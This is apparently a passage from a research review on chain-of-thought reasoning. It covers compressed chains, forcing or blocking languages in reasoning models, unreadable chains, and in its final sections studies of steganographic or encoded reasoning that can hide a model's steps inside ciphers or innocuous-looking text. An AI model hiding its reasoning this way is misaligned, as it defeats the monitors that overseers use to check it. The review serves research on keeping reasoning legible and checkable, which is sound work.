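Harder problems may also need more words. With numbers and equations alone, Claude kept 97% of its gain on GSM8K, 87% on the MMLU-Pro problems and 69% on MATH-500. Competition problems often require the solver to define cases or explain why one is impossible, which is awkward in equations. But GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this pattern, since it kept 91% on MATH-500.

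Some of the answer-only scores are too high to give a proper retained share, because the models evidently wrote out some steps. When told to give only the final answer, Llama averaged 98 tokens on GSM8K and scored 88.6%, and GPT-4o averaged 116 tokens on MATH-500. The models also followed the other instructions only loosely, so a chain of "only numbers or equations" may contain some words.

Lee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could have reached its best accuracy on the MMLU-Pro problems with an average of 121 tokens instead of 586, if the number of tokens each question needs were known in advance. The estimate also assumes that length alone determines whether an answer is right, which the exceptions above call into question.

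Neither study tested reasoning models or science benchmarks. Both used 2024 models that wrote ordinary chains of a few hundred tokens, so the results are weak evidence about a reasoning model whose chain runs to ten thousand tokens.

### Reasoning in the user's language

Users can't check reasoning they can't read, so developers have a practical reason to control the language of a chain. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when developers do this. They tested six open-weight reasoning models on AIME, GPQA and MGSM (grade-school mathematics problems), asking every question in 11 languages.

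Asking a model to reason in a particular language often failed. When the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was asked to reason in French about AIME problems, it nearly always reasoned in English. The researchers then began the chain of thought with a sentence in the requested language, which the model continued. The table shows how often the two largest models used the requested language and how often they answered correctly, in percent.

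| Model | Benchmark | Requested language, instruction only | Requested language, with opening sentence | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
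| Skywork-OR1-32B | GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

The opening sentence lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points on AIME and GPQA but had little effect on MGSM accuracy. One reason is that the models already used the requested language for most MGSM problems. MGSM problems are also easier, so a model may solve them even in a language in which it reasons poorly.

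The language of the reasoning is a more likely cause of the loss than the opening sentence, which might have disrupted the models in any language. The distilled model consistently did better when it reasoned in English, even about questions in other languages, and this advantage was especially clear with the opening sentence. The averages include English, so the loss in the other ten languages may be larger than the table shows.

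Qi and colleagues didn't measure answer-only accuracy, so the share of the gain that the forced chains kept on GPQA is unknown. It would be 52% if Skywork scored 25% on GPQA with no reasoning, but only 26% if it scored 35%.

The smallest model scored 10.5% on GPQA with the instruction alone and 6.9% with the opening sentence. Both scores are far below chance, so many of its outputs probably contained no usable answer.

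Qi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 100 or 250 mathematical solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then used the requested language more often, but its accuracy still suffered. That is very little training, so the result doesn't rule out that a model with much more training could reason equally well in these languages.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarises similar findings from other studies. Keeping the chain of thought in the question's language usually lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks, especially in languages with little training data, but it helps with questions that depend on local culture. Models are also much better at giving the final answer in that language than at keeping a long chain of thought in it.

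Strong chat models lost less of the gain from chain-of-thought when they switched to a language with plenty of training data. Lee and colleagues found that on the MMLU-Pro mathematics problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept about 85% of the gain when reasoning in Chinese, and Llama kept all of it.

### Mixing languages

Some reasoning models switch languages in the middle of a chain of thought, or even of a sentence. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. QwQ-32B-Preview, the model they studied, switched between Chinese and English in 77% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, but in fewer than 1% of its answers to the English versions.

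Many of the switches involved only a single word or phrase. In one Chinese sentence, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. The Chinese alternatives are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. The model also switched to English for technical terms. When it got stuck, it sometimes switched to English for the rest of the chain.

To stop the model from mixing languages, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while it was writing. Accuracy on the Chinese MATH-500 problems fell by 5.6 points. The drop is surprisingly large, since only about 4% of the tokens had been in English. Part of the drop may come from the blocking itself, which pushes the model into wording it would not normally choose.

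On fill-in-the-answer problems from China's college entrance examination, blocking English raised accuracy instead. The model did better on these problems in Chinese, but without the block it still switched to English, so its switches didn't always help. Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help and used it to guide the model's switching, which raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

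DeepSeek-R1's developers found that accuracy fell slightly when they added a reward for staying in one language during training. A model can adapt to such a rule as it trains, so this loss is harder to attribute to a sudden interruption.

Models can also be trained to mix languages deliberately. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used training chains that keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean and put the rest of the reasoning in English. Models usually did better with these chains than with chains entirely in Korean or entirely in English. Korean-only chains clearly lowered accuracy, but they did relatively better on questions about Korean culture.

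In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), at least 70% of the mixing within sentences looked like quotation rather than reasoning in two languages, with the model copying a phrase from the question into an English chain. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing becomes more common on harder tasks, so a simple comparison of mixed and unmixed chains could make mixing look harmful when the lower accuracy is due to harder questions.

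### Chains that become hard to read

Someone who knows both Chinese and English can still read a chain of thought that switches between them. Some reasoning models also write passages that make no sense in any language. A LessWrong discussion connected with *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* gives the example "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. One participant doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, since it repeats the same word, and suspects that o3's writing drifted because nothing in its training kept it close to human language.

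Another LessWrong discussion, connected with *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, raises three possibilities. The model may ignore the gibberish. It may use the gibberish but do just as well with readable text instead. Or it may need the gibberish, so that removing it would lower accuracy. The answer could differ between models. Both discussions offer conjecture and give no accuracy figures.

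One way to test whether accuracy depends on the unreadable passages is to delete them and make the model answer immediately from the remaining text. But that text may already state the answer, so a better test would delete each unreadable passage as soon as the model writes it and let the model continue without it.

Even then, a loss of accuracy could have several causes. Any deletion might disrupt the chain, so researchers would also need to delete readable passages of the same length for comparison. They could replace the gibberish with filler text to check whether the model was only using the extra positions. The experiment with blocked English words suggests that the amount of unreadable text is a poor guide to how much it matters.

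### What a test of encoded reasoning needs

A high score alone doesn't show that a model reasons in a code. If a model gets 85% of the answers right while writing coded steps, it may have solved the problems internally without using those steps.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares coded reasoning with direct answers and with plain chains of thought. Only accuracy above that of direct answers suggests that the coded steps helped. If the model also fails with a plain chain of thought, its failure in code is little evidence that the encoding caused the problem.

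The task should also be one that a model can't do in parallel, unlike a long sum. Schulz and colleagues therefore included a version of the shell game, in which the model must track a ball under one of five cups. But they gave the untrained models only ten moves, which a large network could follow without writing them down, so the answer-only comparison is still necessary.

Another check is to change one of the coded values and let the model continue. If the model was using the written steps, its later values should follow from the changed one. If they return to the correct sequence, the model was probably tracking the values internally. But a changed value is an unusual input, so the test mainly shows whether the model relies on the written or the internal values when they disagree.

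*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) adds a comparison with filler text. This is useful because some newer models do better with filler than with no text, and coded steps might help in the same way.

Copying a message into a code is much easier than reasoning in that code. A model that correctly encodes a list of numbers from its prompt has shown only that it can write the code. A model might also work out the first few results internally and then encode them, which would still be copying.

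### Accuracy with encoded reasoning

Models have mostly done badly when they had to reason in an unfamiliar code, even one that didn't need to pass as ordinary text. Karpov cites *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025), which tested ten models with 28 ciphers and found that they could reason effectively only in the simplest. In the shell-game tests by Schulz and colleagues, eight models used an unreadable form that wasn't disguised as ordinary text. Without extra training, only GPT-5.5 did better this way than when it answered immediately. Models trained in this form soon learned to write correct steps in it, so the poor results without training may partly reflect a lack of practice.

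Hiding the steps inside text that appears to be about something else is harder still. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, found that a model was more accurate on a toy task with encoded steps than when answering directly. Karpov found that accuracy collapsed with hidden reasoning, although models using plain chains of thought solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task. Schulz and colleagues mostly found no gain over answering directly, except on one task especially favourable to hidden reasoning.

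These results on hidden encodings come largely from synthetic tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles and tracking a changing state, so they don't measure how much of the chain-of-thought gain survives encoding on GPQA-Diamond or any other science benchmark.
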